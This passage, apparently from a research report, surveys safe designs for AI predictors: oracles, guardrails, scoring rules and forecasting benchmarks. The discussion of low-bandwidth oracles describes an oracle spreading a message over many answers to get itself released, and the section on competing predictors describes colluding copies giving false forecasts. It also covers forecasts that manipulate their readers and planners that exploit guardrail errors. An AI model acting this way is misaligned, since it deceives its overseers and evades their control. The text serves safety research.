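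They also limit how false the best-scoring answer can be. For squared error and two outcomes, their bound amounts to

|announced − real| ≤ L × |announced − 0.5|,

where L is the most that the real chance can change per unit of change in the announced one. At the water company L is 0.6, so the bound for an announcement of 1 is 0.3, and the actual gap is 0.2. With L at 0.1, the gap could never exceed 0.05. A predictor with little influence over an event therefore has little to gain from lying about it, at least for a single answer.

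In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated patterns of reaction, the best-scoring list of probabilities was on average 0.10 away from the real one and 0.15 away from the self-consistent one. The simulations used simple mathematical models, so we can't infer from them how large the errors would be in a real market or town.

When there are only two outcomes and designers know a limit on L, they can choose a scoring rule that keeps the error as small as they like. But the rule makes accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others. With L at 0.6 and an error limit of 0.01 by the paper's measure of distance, a small misreport near 2/3 is penalized about 1,200 times as heavily as the same misreport near 1/2, so a network trained with this rule might forecast poorly near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that any rule with such a strong guarantee has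 a similar imbalance, and that with three outcomes no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

Another approach is to grade each new answer against the outcomes that the previous answer produced, so the predictor can't improve its score by changing the outcome. If the water company first announces 0.9, the real chance is 0.74. It then announces 0.74, which makes the real chance 0.644. Announcing 0.644 makes it 0.586, and the answers approach 0.5. Much of the research on performative prediction is about repeated cycles like this. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's aim as finding methods for producing models that work well on the data those models bring about.

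The drawback appears when several answers are self-consistent. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper that publishes an AI's forecast of the probability of a bank run, where 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-consistent. Retraining leads to 0.1 from a first guess of 0.5, and to 0.9 from a first guess of 0.7. The bank's prospects therefore depend on where training started, even though the predictor has no stake in whether the bank survives.

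Ordinary training on past records doesn't reward this manipulation, because the model's answers can't change those records. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways it could still arise, even without the selection on results that consequence-invariant training forbids. A model might search through possible answers for the one with the best expected score. Or a model trained only on history might behave differently in use, once it can detect that its answers have effects. Neither is easy to rule out by reading the training code.

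### Grading answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs for oracles that would escape if they could. One, the *counterfactual oracle*, earns reward only when nobody sees its answer.

Each time the oracle answers, a random event determines whether the system hides the answer from people. If the answer is hidden, an automated system waits for the outcome and grades the answer with a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, the oracle receives zero reward and shuts down before people read the answer. Persuading a reader earns the oracle nothing, so its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains in terms of cause and effect that the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world because the state of that world doesn't affect its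 reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the forecast, each company earned a fixed amount. When people did see it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the network learned to predict 6, and publishing that forecast raised the actual profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. A self-consistent forecast for that company, one that would still be correct after publication, would have been 10.5.

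Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, because it assumes nobody reads it, while the person who asked was always going to read it. If the chance of a water shortage is 0.3 when the company publishes nothing, a counterfactual oracle would report 0.3, and publishing that figure would raise the chance to 0.38.

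This objection is serious if the reader wants to know what will happen, but weaker if the reader wants to know what to prevent. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that are self-negating. Operators can use a flood forecast for a world where nobody reads it to see what they would be preventing, much as they can use a forecast that assumes a gate stays shut.

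The design also requires many questions. If the system erases one answer in 100, collecting 1,000 graded answers takes about 100,000 questions, and the people whose answers are erased get none. An automated system must be able to check the outcome, so if the question is whether a treatment works, someone has to try the treatment even when the answer is hidden. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant that erases answers only inside the model used for planning. People then receive all the real answers, but the result depends on how well that model represents a world without those answers.

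Other oracles can undo the protection. Suppose the system erases one oracle's forecast of a shortage, then the company asks a second oracle the same question and publishes its answer. The first oracle's reward then depends on a world where people read a forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again after an erasure. One company could follow that rule, but it would be harder to enforce if several companies ran oracles on the same subject and erased answers at different times. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* adds that safety depends on exactly which imaginary world the oracle predicts and how the model represents it. The versions that researchers have some idea how to build are less safe than some they don't know how to build.

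### Limiting what an answer can carry

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, can only choose from a list of answers that people have judged safe. Choosing one of N answers conveys at most log₂ N bits, so the length of the list limits how much information an answer can carry.

| Form of the answer | Possible answers | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
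| One of 26 companies | 26 | 4.7 bits |
| A probability to two decimals | 101 | 6.7 bits |
| A plan of 500 word-pieces, from a vocabulary of 50,000 | 50,000⁵⁰⁰ | about 7,800 bits |

Before asking a yes-or-no question, people can work out what they would do after each answer. They could do the same for each of the 101 whole-number percentages from 0% to 100%, especially if a simple rule uses the number. Nobody can do this for every possible 500-token plan, and a plan that long also has enough space to persuade its reader.

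But a short answer can still have a large effect. If the water company's oracle can only answer 0 or 1, the chance of a shortage is either 0.2 or 0.8, depending on its answer. Each answer comes true 80% of the time, so grading the oracle on accuracy doesn't reward it for choosing the better outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider questions like this the worst ones to ask, because the oracle determines the outcome instead of describing it. Good questions are those where announcing an answer doesn't change which answer is best.

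They also suggest a way to ask questions whose answers people can't easily grade, such as which research project is most likely to succeed. A funder would support the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice did. The oracle chooses from a list of projects people already know about, so it can't propose a new one.

A hundred yes-or-no answers carry up to 100 bits, so an oracle that maximizes its total reward could spread a dangerous message over many harmless replies. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require each reward to depend on only one answer. Splitting a question between oracles carries the same risk. If people consider 5 bits safe but need to choose among 1,024 possibilities, which takes 10 bits, they might ask each of two oracles for half the answer. The oracles could then each supply part of a message that gets both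 of them released, unless people can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

### Making predictors compete

Another way to avoid the problem is to ask what would happen after each possible action, as the reservoir's operators do for each gate setting. The prediction then doesn't have to account for how the operators will respond to it, but the predictor can still influence which action they choose.

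Hudson illustrates this with an example from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm. Action A succeeds with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.25. The decision maker picks whichever seems more likely to succeed, and the predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. If it is honest, the decision maker picks A, and its expected score is

0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.69.

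If it claims that A has only a 0.2 chance, the decision maker picks B. The predictor was honest about B, so its expected score is

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.56.

Lying about A pays because failure after B is easier to predict. Nobody discovers the lie, because nobody tries A.

Hudson proposes using two or more predictors and subtracting the average score of the others from each one's score, so the scores always add up to zero. A predictor then gains nothing by steering people towards a predictable action, because doing so raises every predictor's score equally. The decision maker also believes the most favourable prediction for each action. If one predictor predicts 0.2 for A and the other honestly predicts 0.5, the decision maker picks A. Before the subtraction, the dishonest predictor's expected score is −0.92 and the honest one's is −0.69. After the subtraction, their expected scores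 are −0.22 and +0.22.

Hudson proved that in every equilibrium, meaning every situation where no predictor can gain by changing only its own answers, the decision maker picks the best action and all the predictors are honest about it. Any symmetric scoring rule with this property must be zero-sum. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so nobody has to write down which ones people prefer. The number of actions needn't be a great obstacle. A decision maker could find the best of 1,024 actions in 10 comparisons by repeatedly comparing one half of the remaining options with the other.

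Hudson tested this in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, whose true probabilities came from a randomly generated network. He deliberately let the predictors learn from their influence on the decision during training. Without competition, they became more accurate about whichever action was taken but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. When they competed under zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy rose and the decision maker's results kept improving. Another experiment started with predictors that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two different predictions from the same model reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for it.

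The proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities, which no real predictor does. They also assume that each predictor acts only to maximize its score. If two copies of a model shared some other goal, they could give the same false prediction and each score zero, as they would if both were honest. Either could raise its score by being honest while the other was not, but it might not do so if it prioritized the shared goal.

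The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. In Hudson's example of a professor choosing a restaurant, if the options don't specify the meal, a predictor can still influence what the professor orders by forecasting disappointment. The water company would have the same problem if its options were "repair the pipe" and "wait", because it might publish the forecasts and set off hoarding either way. It would have to keep the forecasts private or include the announcement in each option.

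### Treating publication as an intervention

In the Scientist AI design, Bengio and colleagues make the announcement part of the question. The scaffold can query the predictor for the chance of a shortage if the company were to publish 0.7, then repeat the query for other numbers. The predictor has to treat the published number as set by the system, not as evidence about the past. Normally, a good model's forecast of a 0.9 chance of a shortage is evidence that the reservoir is already low. If somebody simply types 0.9 into the bulletin, the reservoir is no lower than before, but residents will still fill their bathtubs.

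If the predictor's replies were accurate, they would show that publishing p leads to 0.2 + 0.6p, and the scaffold could then solve p = 0.2 + 0.6p to get the self-consistent answer, 0.5. The predictor only describes what each announcement would do, and the scaffold decides what to publish.

If several answers are self-consistent, the scaffold chooses between them by criteria that people have written down and can audit. If none are, it can pick the answer closest to the real chance that results from publishing it. For the question about a flood today, an answer of 0.02 leaves the gate shut, so the real chance is 0.05, a difference of 0.03. An answer of 0.021 opens the gate, so the real chance is 0, a difference of 0.021. To three decimal places, 0.021 is therefore the closest answer, even though publishing it prevents the flood. The outcome is acceptable here, but readers would need to know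 that the number is not a forecast in the usual sense.

Getting accurate replies is still an open problem, because the company publishes one number each day and learns only what happened after publishing it. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. It is unknown whether a predictor could learn from these results how a town would react to an unprecedented warning.

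### When several answers would come true

Heitzig's main concern is the choice between self-consistent answers. Suppose a founder asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will read the reply. An answer of 0.1 would drive away money and effort and make the chance 0.1, while an answer of 0.9 would attract them and make it 0.9. An answer of 0.8 would also prove correct, but it is unstable because a slightly higher or lower answer would move the chance away from 0.8.

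All three answers are accurate, so the founder's question doesn't settle which one the oracle should give. But the choice largely determines whether her company survives. An oracle that picks one is making a decision, and a capable system could learn to pick answers that lead to outcomes it prefers. Choosing by a readable rule in the scaffold, such as the least predicted harm, would still be a decision about her company, but people could at least inspect the rule.

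Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities instead of one. The set must consist of exactly the probabilities that could result from a reader adopting any part of it, including none of it. Partial adoption matters because a reader might narrow the set down and act on only some of it. Requiring only that the result fall somewhere in the set would be too weak, because the set from 0 to 1 would always pass. Heitzig proved that there is always a smallest set of this kind, so the oracle has no choice about which set to report.

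If the answer has to be an interval, the oracle can use a simple calculation. It starts with the chance of the event without an announcement, calculates what the chance would be if it announced that number, and repeats the step with each new result. The interval runs from the starting number to the one where the sequence settles. For the water company, the sequence begins 0.3, 0.38, 0.428 and settles at 0.5, so the oracle reports "between 0.3 and 0.5". This shortcut requires that a higher announcement never lowers the chance, that the chance changes without jumps, and that announcing a range never causes an outcome that announcing a single number from it couldn't cause. The first condition excludes self-negating predictions such as most flood warnings, but the general method still covers them.

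In Heitzig's start-up example, the chance of success is 0.4 if the oracle stays silent, and wide ranges unsettle the founder. One version of the method reports the smallest set, which contains 0.1 but leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because a sequence starting at 0.4 drifts downwards. Another version includes every self-consistent answer and reports everything from 0.1 to 0.9. Heitzig calls this choice "a real modelling decision". People make it in advance for all questions, which is better than leaving it to the oracle, but it could still matter a great deal to the founder, because investors who see only low numbers may leave a company they would have supported after seeing 0.9.

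A range is also harder to act on. Heitzig suggests that a guardrail could use the highest probability of harm in the range, and could defer a decision as well as allow or block it. Like the Scientist AI scaffold, the calculation requires information about what would happen after answers that the oracle never gives. Heitzig lists how to estimate this as an open question. The paper contains proofs and worked examples, but no tests on a trained predictor.

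### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A performative prediction, meaning one that influences the outcome it predicts, can do harm even if the model has no incentive to manipulate anyone. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) examines medical models that predict how patients will fare and so influence who gets treatment. The paper uses proofs and numerical experiments, but no patient records.

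Their main example is a medical centre that has been giving radiotherapy to everyone with a certain late-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to use a model to predict survival and treat only the patients predicted to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they lose the treatment. But their tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is withdrawing it from the people it helps most.

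The usual checks might miss this, as an invented example shows. Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours and a 0.6 chance of surviving six months. The rest have fast-growing tumours and a 0.4 chance if treated, or 0.2 if not. The model was trained on records in which everyone was treated, so it predicts 0.6 for the first group and 0.4 for the second. The centre then treats only patients with a predicted chance above 0.5. As a result, 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months than if all had been treated.

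Hospitals often judge a model by its *discrimination*, which is how well it ranks patients who survive above those who don't. A common measure, the AUC, is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. In this example, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 after the centre starts using the model. The model looks better because the harm has widened the gap between the two groups.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that this can happen in a simple setting with two groups of patients, where doctors previously treated everyone or no one. In their numerical experiments, harmful policies sometimes came with an AUC increase of more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. The opposite also occurs. A model that directs treatment to high-risk patients may save many of them, which makes its predictions look worse and might lead a hospital to stop using it.

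Calibration is more informative. In the radiotherapy example, the model still predicts 0.4 for patients who now have a 0.2 chance, so a calibration check would show that something had changed. But van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it can't have improved anyone's outcome. Either it changed nobody's treatment, or it changed treatment only where that made no difference. A useful model therefore has to lose some calibration when doctors begin to act on it.

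Retraining the model would hide the problem. It would learn to predict 0.2 for fast-growing tumours, the centre would continue to withhold treatment, and 0.2 would be correct. Under the centre's rule, no other prediction for those patients would remain correct once the centre acted on it. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, reaches a similar but more general conclusion, proving that predictions of social events can always be made accurate by a statistical standard but that these accurate predictions are often undesirable.

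*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a risk in using survival predictions to decide who gets a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. If a hospital denies the machine to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, fewer of them may survive. Nobody would learn if the technology had improved enough to save them.

For the radiotherapy patients, the better question is how likely each one is to survive with treatment and without it. The answers, 0.4 and 0.2, would show that treatment doubles the chance. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict outcomes under each treatment, or the difference treatment makes. These models need data from randomized trials, or records good enough to account for why some patients got treatment and others didn't. To find out whether using a model helps, the researchers also recommend giving it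 to some randomly selected caregivers and not to others, then comparing how their patients fare.

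## Turning estimates into numbers a rule can use

Hospitals that ask about survival under each treatment and reservoir operators who ask about each gate setting still have to decide how far to trust the answers. The errors that matter for the gate rule are those that put an estimate on the wrong side of 0.02, and an average accuracy score doesn't measure how often the operators' estimator makes them.

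### Calibration near the threshold

In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) point out that an overconfident forecaster can still get a good squared-error score if it separates events that happen from events that don't. They therefore also report the expected calibration error. They sort forecasts into ten equal bands between 0 and 1, then find the gap in each band between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each band.

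Even this measure could miss a serious fault at the reservoir, because every forecast below 0.1 falls into the same band. Suppose the model forecasts 0.01 on days when the true chance of a flood is 0.05, and 0.05 on equally many days when the true chance is 0.01. The average forecast and the average chance are both 0.03, so the expected gap is zero. Yet the rule opens the gate on the safer days and leaves it shut on the dangerous ones. To catch this, the operators would need much narrower bands around 0.02, with enough days in each.

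A model can also rank cases well but give inaccurate probabilities. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a language model estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The estimates averaged 0.617, but the model solved only nine, about 10%. Answering 0.5 every time would have given a smaller squared error. Still, in a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time. A mathematician could use these estimates to choose what to try first, but a rule to attempt everything above 0.5 would waste most of the effort.

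If forecasts of about 0.6 have come true 10% of the time, a program can replace 0.6 with 0.1, provided the pattern continues. Training can also improve calibration. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a small open model on about 2,100 forecasting questions, which reduced its calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128, lower than that of any leading model in the comparison, including Claude Opus 4.5. But 0.128 is more than six times the gate rule's threshold, so the operators would need to know whether the errors are much smaller for forecasts near zero.

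### Error margins and declining to answer

Suppose the operators know that the flood estimate may be wrong by up to 0.015 in either direction. An estimate of 0.01 then means that the true chance could be as high as 0.025. To be sure of opening the gate whenever the true chance is above 0.02, the rule has to open it at any estimate above

0.02 − 0.015 = 0.005.

The margin causes more false openings. Suppose the model outputs 0.01 on 100 days. If that estimate is exactly right, opening the gate every day costs 200, while leaving it shut would have led to 100 in expected flood damage. If the true chance was 0.025 on all those days, the expected damage would have been 250, so the margin saves 50.

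The margin is therefore not always the cheapest policy. If days with an estimate of 0.01 have a 1% chance of flooding on average, a threshold of 0.02 still minimizes the expected cost, however much individual days vary. A margin makes more sense if the operators don't know whether the estimates tend to be too high or too low, if something might push the estimates down, or if they would pay extra to avoid a flood.

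The rule could also refer doubtful cases to an engineer. With the same possible error, it could keep the gate shut at estimates up to 0.005, open it above 0.035, and refer anything in between. This avoids many false openings, but the operators need a safe setting for the gate while the engineer decides, and enough engineers to handle the referrals.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the Scientist AI could give a confidence interval with each probability, so that it could reject questions when its answer was unreliable. This works only if the model's stated uncertainty matches its actual errors, and the match may be worst in unusual cases. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) tested language models on rare diseases. For a model with 32 billion weights, calibration error rose from 0.42 on the less rare diseases to 0.73 on the rarest. The likelihood that the model assigned to its own answers ranked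 right answers above wrong ones 79% of the time for the less rare diseases, but only 36% for the rarest. For the rarest diseases, declining to answer when this likelihood was low would therefore have tended to remove right answers and keep wrong ones.

The same model ranked its answers well when it stated its confidence in words. But the language models got so few answers right that ranking could not help much. Among the rarest cases, they were right on only 2% to 18% of the tenth where they were most confident. Systems that used a retrieval program first were right on 74% to 83% of the tenth they ranked highest. An estimator that is nearly always wrong needs better information, because letting it decline only limits the damage.

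### Conformal prediction

The operators can also use the model's past errors to calculate a margin for a forecast, such as tomorrow's water level, without relying on the model's stated confidence. *Conformal prediction* is a way to do this with a guarantee.

1. The operators set aside 99 past days that played no part in training.
2. They run the model on each day and record how far its forecast was from the actual level.
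3. They sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest. The 90th is 12 centimetres.
4. When the model forecasts 340 centimetres for tomorrow, they report a range of 328 to 352.

The range has at least a 90% chance of containing tomorrow's level. If tomorrow is the same kind of day as the other 99, the model's error tomorrow is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and in 90 of those places it is no bigger than 12 centimetres. More generally, to cover a fraction 1 − α of cases using n past days, the operators take the error in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The argument works for any model and any distribution of errors, but a bad model gives wide ranges.

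For the gate, only water above the forecast matters. The operators could rank the 99 days by how far the water rose above the forecast, from smallest to largest, and use the 98th value as their margin. The chance of a bigger rise would then be at most 2%, in line with the rule's threshold. But 99 days aren't enough for a guarantee above 99%, and a 99.9% guarantee would require 999 days.

The guarantee is also an average over all kinds of days. If one day in ten is stormy, the ranges could be right on every calm day and wrong on every stormy one and still be right 90% of the time. The operators could calculate a separate margin for storms, but recording 99 stormy days might take them years.

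The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that the past days and tomorrow would be just as likely to occur in any other order. A changing climate or a new dam upstream breaks this assumption. A planner can also break it by using the forecasts to pick a gate schedule, because the schedule with the best forecast is not a typical one. Some versions widen the range after every miss, which can bring the long-run average back to 90%, but only after misses that may have included a flood.

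### Acting on the worst plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a margin that doesn't require the future to resemble the past in this way. They consider a list of theories about the world, each with a probability based on the evidence so far. For example, engineers might have three theories about a seal in the dam and want to know how likely a flood is if they fill the reservoir.

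| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of a flood if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The seal is sound | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| The seal is worn | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| The seal is about to fail | 0.01 | 0.60 |

The average chance of a flood, weighted by each theory's probability, is about 0.011, so a rule with a limit of 0.02 would let the engineers fill the reservoir. The cautious alternative is to use the highest chance given by any plausible theory. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it.

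With α at 0.05, the worn seal is plausible because 0.09 is more than 5% of 0.99, but the failing seal is not because 0.01 is less than 5% of 1. The rule therefore uses the worn seal's 0.05 and rejects the plan. With α at 0.2, only the sound seal remains, so the rule uses its 0.001 and accepts the plan. With α at 0.005, all three theories remain and the rule uses the failing seal's 0.60.

Bengio and colleagues proved that if α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays on the plausible list at every step. While it is on the list, the estimate the rule uses is never lower than the true chance of harm. The proof requires the true theory to be on the original list.

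This method can also help when the source of evidence might fail. Suppose there are two theories of what a flood is, high water or a high reading on a water gauge. As long as the gauge works, both theories fit the data equally well, and with a small enough α, both remain plausible. If tampering with the gauge is harmful under the first theory, the rule can reject a plan to tamper before anyone has done it.

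With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ at 0.05, α must be below about 0.00005, which is so small that many far-fetched theories count as plausible. Some of them are likely to predict disaster whatever the engineers do. A list of theories detailed enough to describe the real world would be much longer, so α would have to be even smaller.

The problem appeared in their own experiment, which used 1,024 possible theories. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions with uncertain rewards, and any reward above a fixed limit caused an explosion that ended the episode. Over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps, a guardrail with α close to 0 rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, so explosions were frequent. In between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average over theories and showed no clear advantage,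 sometimes earning less reward with more explosions and sometimes the reverse. When α was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions with a true 0.5 chance of an explosion, though it often overestimated the danger of safer ones.

The open problems that Bengio and colleagues list include how to limit this overcaution, how to find the most worrying plausible theory quickly enough, and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit mistakes in the risk estimates.

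### How search selects errors

This can happen even when an agent isn't trying to exploit mistakes. Suppose the limit is 0.02 and a planning program proposes several gate schedules, each with a true flood chance of 0.03, so the rule should reject them all. The estimator's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation s of 0.005. Each schedule has about a 2% chance of being estimated below the limit, but the chance that at least one will be is 21% with 10 schedules and 90% with 100.

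| Number of schedules | Average error in favour of the best-looking one | Its average estimated flood chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5s | 0.022 |
| 100 | 2.5s | 0.017 |
| 1,000 | 3.2s | 0.014 |

Even when the estimates are right on average, the planner picks the option whose estimate errs most in its favor. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. A planner that considers more options therefore makes the same veto less reliable.

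An exact Bayesian estimate would not have this problem. If the evidence showed that schedules of this type nearly always carry a risk of about 0.03, a surprisingly low figure would be mostly noise, and the estimator would raise it. Real networks only approximate such estimates, so a search can still find schedules whose risk they underestimate. The effect is smaller when similar schedules share the same errors, or when the real differences between schedules are much larger than the errors. The operators can also check the chosen schedule with a second model. If its errors are unrelated to those of the first, its estimate will be about 0.03 on average, however many schedules the planner tried.

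The problem is worse for planners that use learned world models, because the models' errors vary in size. MuZero's learned model, for instance, became less accurate the more a policy differed from the one that had gathered its training data. Suppose a planner scores 1,000 schedules that all have a true value of 0. The errors have a standard deviation of 1 for the 900 familiar schedules and 5 for the 100 unfamiliar ones. The highest score then averages about 3.2 among the familiar schedules and about 12.5 among the unfamiliar ones, so the planner will almost always choose a schedule from the group the model scores least accurately.

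A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty. If the planner subtracts three standard deviations from each score, the best familiar schedule scores about 0.2 and the best unfamiliar one about −2.5. The planner now picks a familiar schedule roughly nine times out of ten, and the winning score is much closer to the true value. But an unfamiliar schedule that was truly better by 10 would score −5 on average and usually lose. The penalty also requires a good estimate of the model's uncertainty. Engineers often estimate it by training several models and measuring how much they disagree, but this misses any mistake the models share.

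Bengio told 80,000 Hours about a similar danger. If developers train a policy separately from its guardrail and the policy is much smarter, it could find actions that the guardrail wrongly accepts, similar to how people find prompts that get past a chatbot's safeguards.

### What a clean test record supports

Developers could instead test the whole system many times and count the failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

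p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, the developers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the rate were 1% or higher, they would have had at most about a 5% chance of seeing no failures. To support a rate below one in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, and for one in a million, about three million. At a reservoir with 20 dangerous storms a year, 300 trials would take 15 years. A simulator could run them in an afternoon, but the result would depend on how well it represents storms.

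The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble actual use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) focuses its experiments on cases where they don't. The sample used to forecast an AI system's risks usually lacked a rare, high-risk kind of task that appeared later, so the forecasts were too low. Suppose a certain kind of storm makes up one in 1,000 test cases and the system fails whenever it occurs. A set of 300 random tests has a 74% chance of not including that storm. The developers' conclusion that the failure rate is below 1% is correct for the test cases, but if the storm makes up one in 20 cases in actual use, the system will fail at least 5% of the time.

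### How good AI forecasters are in late 2026

The best AI systems are now about as accurate as leading human forecasters on ordinary questions about politics, business and similar subjects. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which ten of the best bots and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions, and it combines each group's answers into a team forecast. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

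100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome / professionals' probability for it).

In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.03, roughly what they would get for giving the actual outcome a 41% chance when the professionals gave it 50%. In spring 2026 they averaged −1.25, but the contest had only 99 shared questions and the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have had a modest real advantage. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a further rise to −0.26, a gap that chance could easily explain. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

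Another comparison is with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. But the institute acknowledges the problem and planned to collect new human forecasts in fall 2026. The objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus tournaments, where people and bots forecast the same questions at about the same time.

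ForecastBench also gives forecasters the current market price on some questions. According to a forum post by Dominus (2026), none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had demonstrably beaten that price, so a system could do well on those questions largely by copying it. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this by blocking prediction-market websites. Their leading agents still matched Polymarket's accuracy on 54 of its questions, which suggests that they can forecast well without copying the price.

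Estimates as good as the best people's still contain a lot of error. Wang and colleagues tested agents on 287 questions as of 1 July 2026, using models that included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The best agent's squared error was only about 31% lower than that of always answering 0.5. On about a quarter of the questions, the agents did worse on average than if they had answered 0.5. Some trusted unofficial reports over newer official statements, or applied correct evidence to the wrong case.

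Models with similar accuracy can differ in calibration. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) evaluated four AI agents on 104 football matches. The agents made similar predictions and none beat the betting market, but their calibration differed sharply. An operator who chose among them by accuracy alone could easily get one whose probabilities are too poorly calibrated to use with a threshold.

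The gate rule needs good estimates of rare events, but these estimates are hard to test because the events seldom happen. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, avoid this problem by using simulated worlds. They pause a simulation and ask a model to forecast what happens next from a written report. They then run the simulation 1,000 times from the same point to find the true probabilities. In a city-building game, they asked 24 models about events with a true chance of at most 0.05. The true chances averaged 0.015, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 0.05 to 0.30. A gate rule that used these forecasts would open far too often.

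This test makes the models look worse than they are. A sensible forecaster who can't tell whether a chance is 0.01 or 0.20 will answer with something in between, and the test keeps only the cases where it was 0.01. Forecasts based on how often similar events happened in other simulated cities have the same handicap, and sixteen of the models beat them. More capable models overestimated less. Lee and colleagues also used the lowest reasoning settings where they could, so the models might have done better with more reasoning.

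The models were overconfident in other ways. In a strategy game, ranges that should have contained the outcome 90% of the time contained it only 22% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. At the longest horizon, 56% of outcomes exceeded a level that at most 25% should have exceeded. Lee and colleagues found the same fault in forecasts of historical measles cases in the United States. An operator who used these ranges as error margins would take much more risk than the stated figures implied.

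A rule that compares actions also needs conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a flood if the gate stays shut. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. In the strategy game, Lee and colleagues revealed one fact about the future and asked the models to revise their forecasts. When the fact mattered, the models revised in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but they misjudged the size of the change so badly that their accuracy didn't improve on average.

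The models did better at predicting the effect of a vaccination campaign in a simulated epidemic, where all 23 models with complete answers beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. But without vaccination, only seven of 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations applied to the same report. Operators with good equations for their river may do better to keep using them and use a language model only to estimate what the equations leave out.

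## Writing and checking the decision rule

Some of the reservoir operators' flood estimates will be wrong, however they combine river equations with a learned model. They need a decision rule that limits the damage from these errors, and they need to know how much a proof about that rule would establish.

The proof that the gate opens exactly when 100p is more than 2 required no facts about rivers, because it concerned only what the program does with its input. But the town cares about whether water ever passes the top of the wall. To prove that it never does, the operators would also have to describe how fast the water can rise and how long the gate takes to open.

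A proof also can't establish that the rule is the one people need. Suppose someone enters the cost of a flood as 10 instead of 100. The gate now opens only when p is above 0.2, and a proof would confirm that it follows this rule. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants, distinguishes verification from validation. The proof is a form of verification, which checks that a system meets its *specification*, a precise statement of which outcomes or behaviours are acceptable. Catching the missing zero requires validation, which checks that the specification and the finished system meet people's needs.

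### The parts of a guarantee

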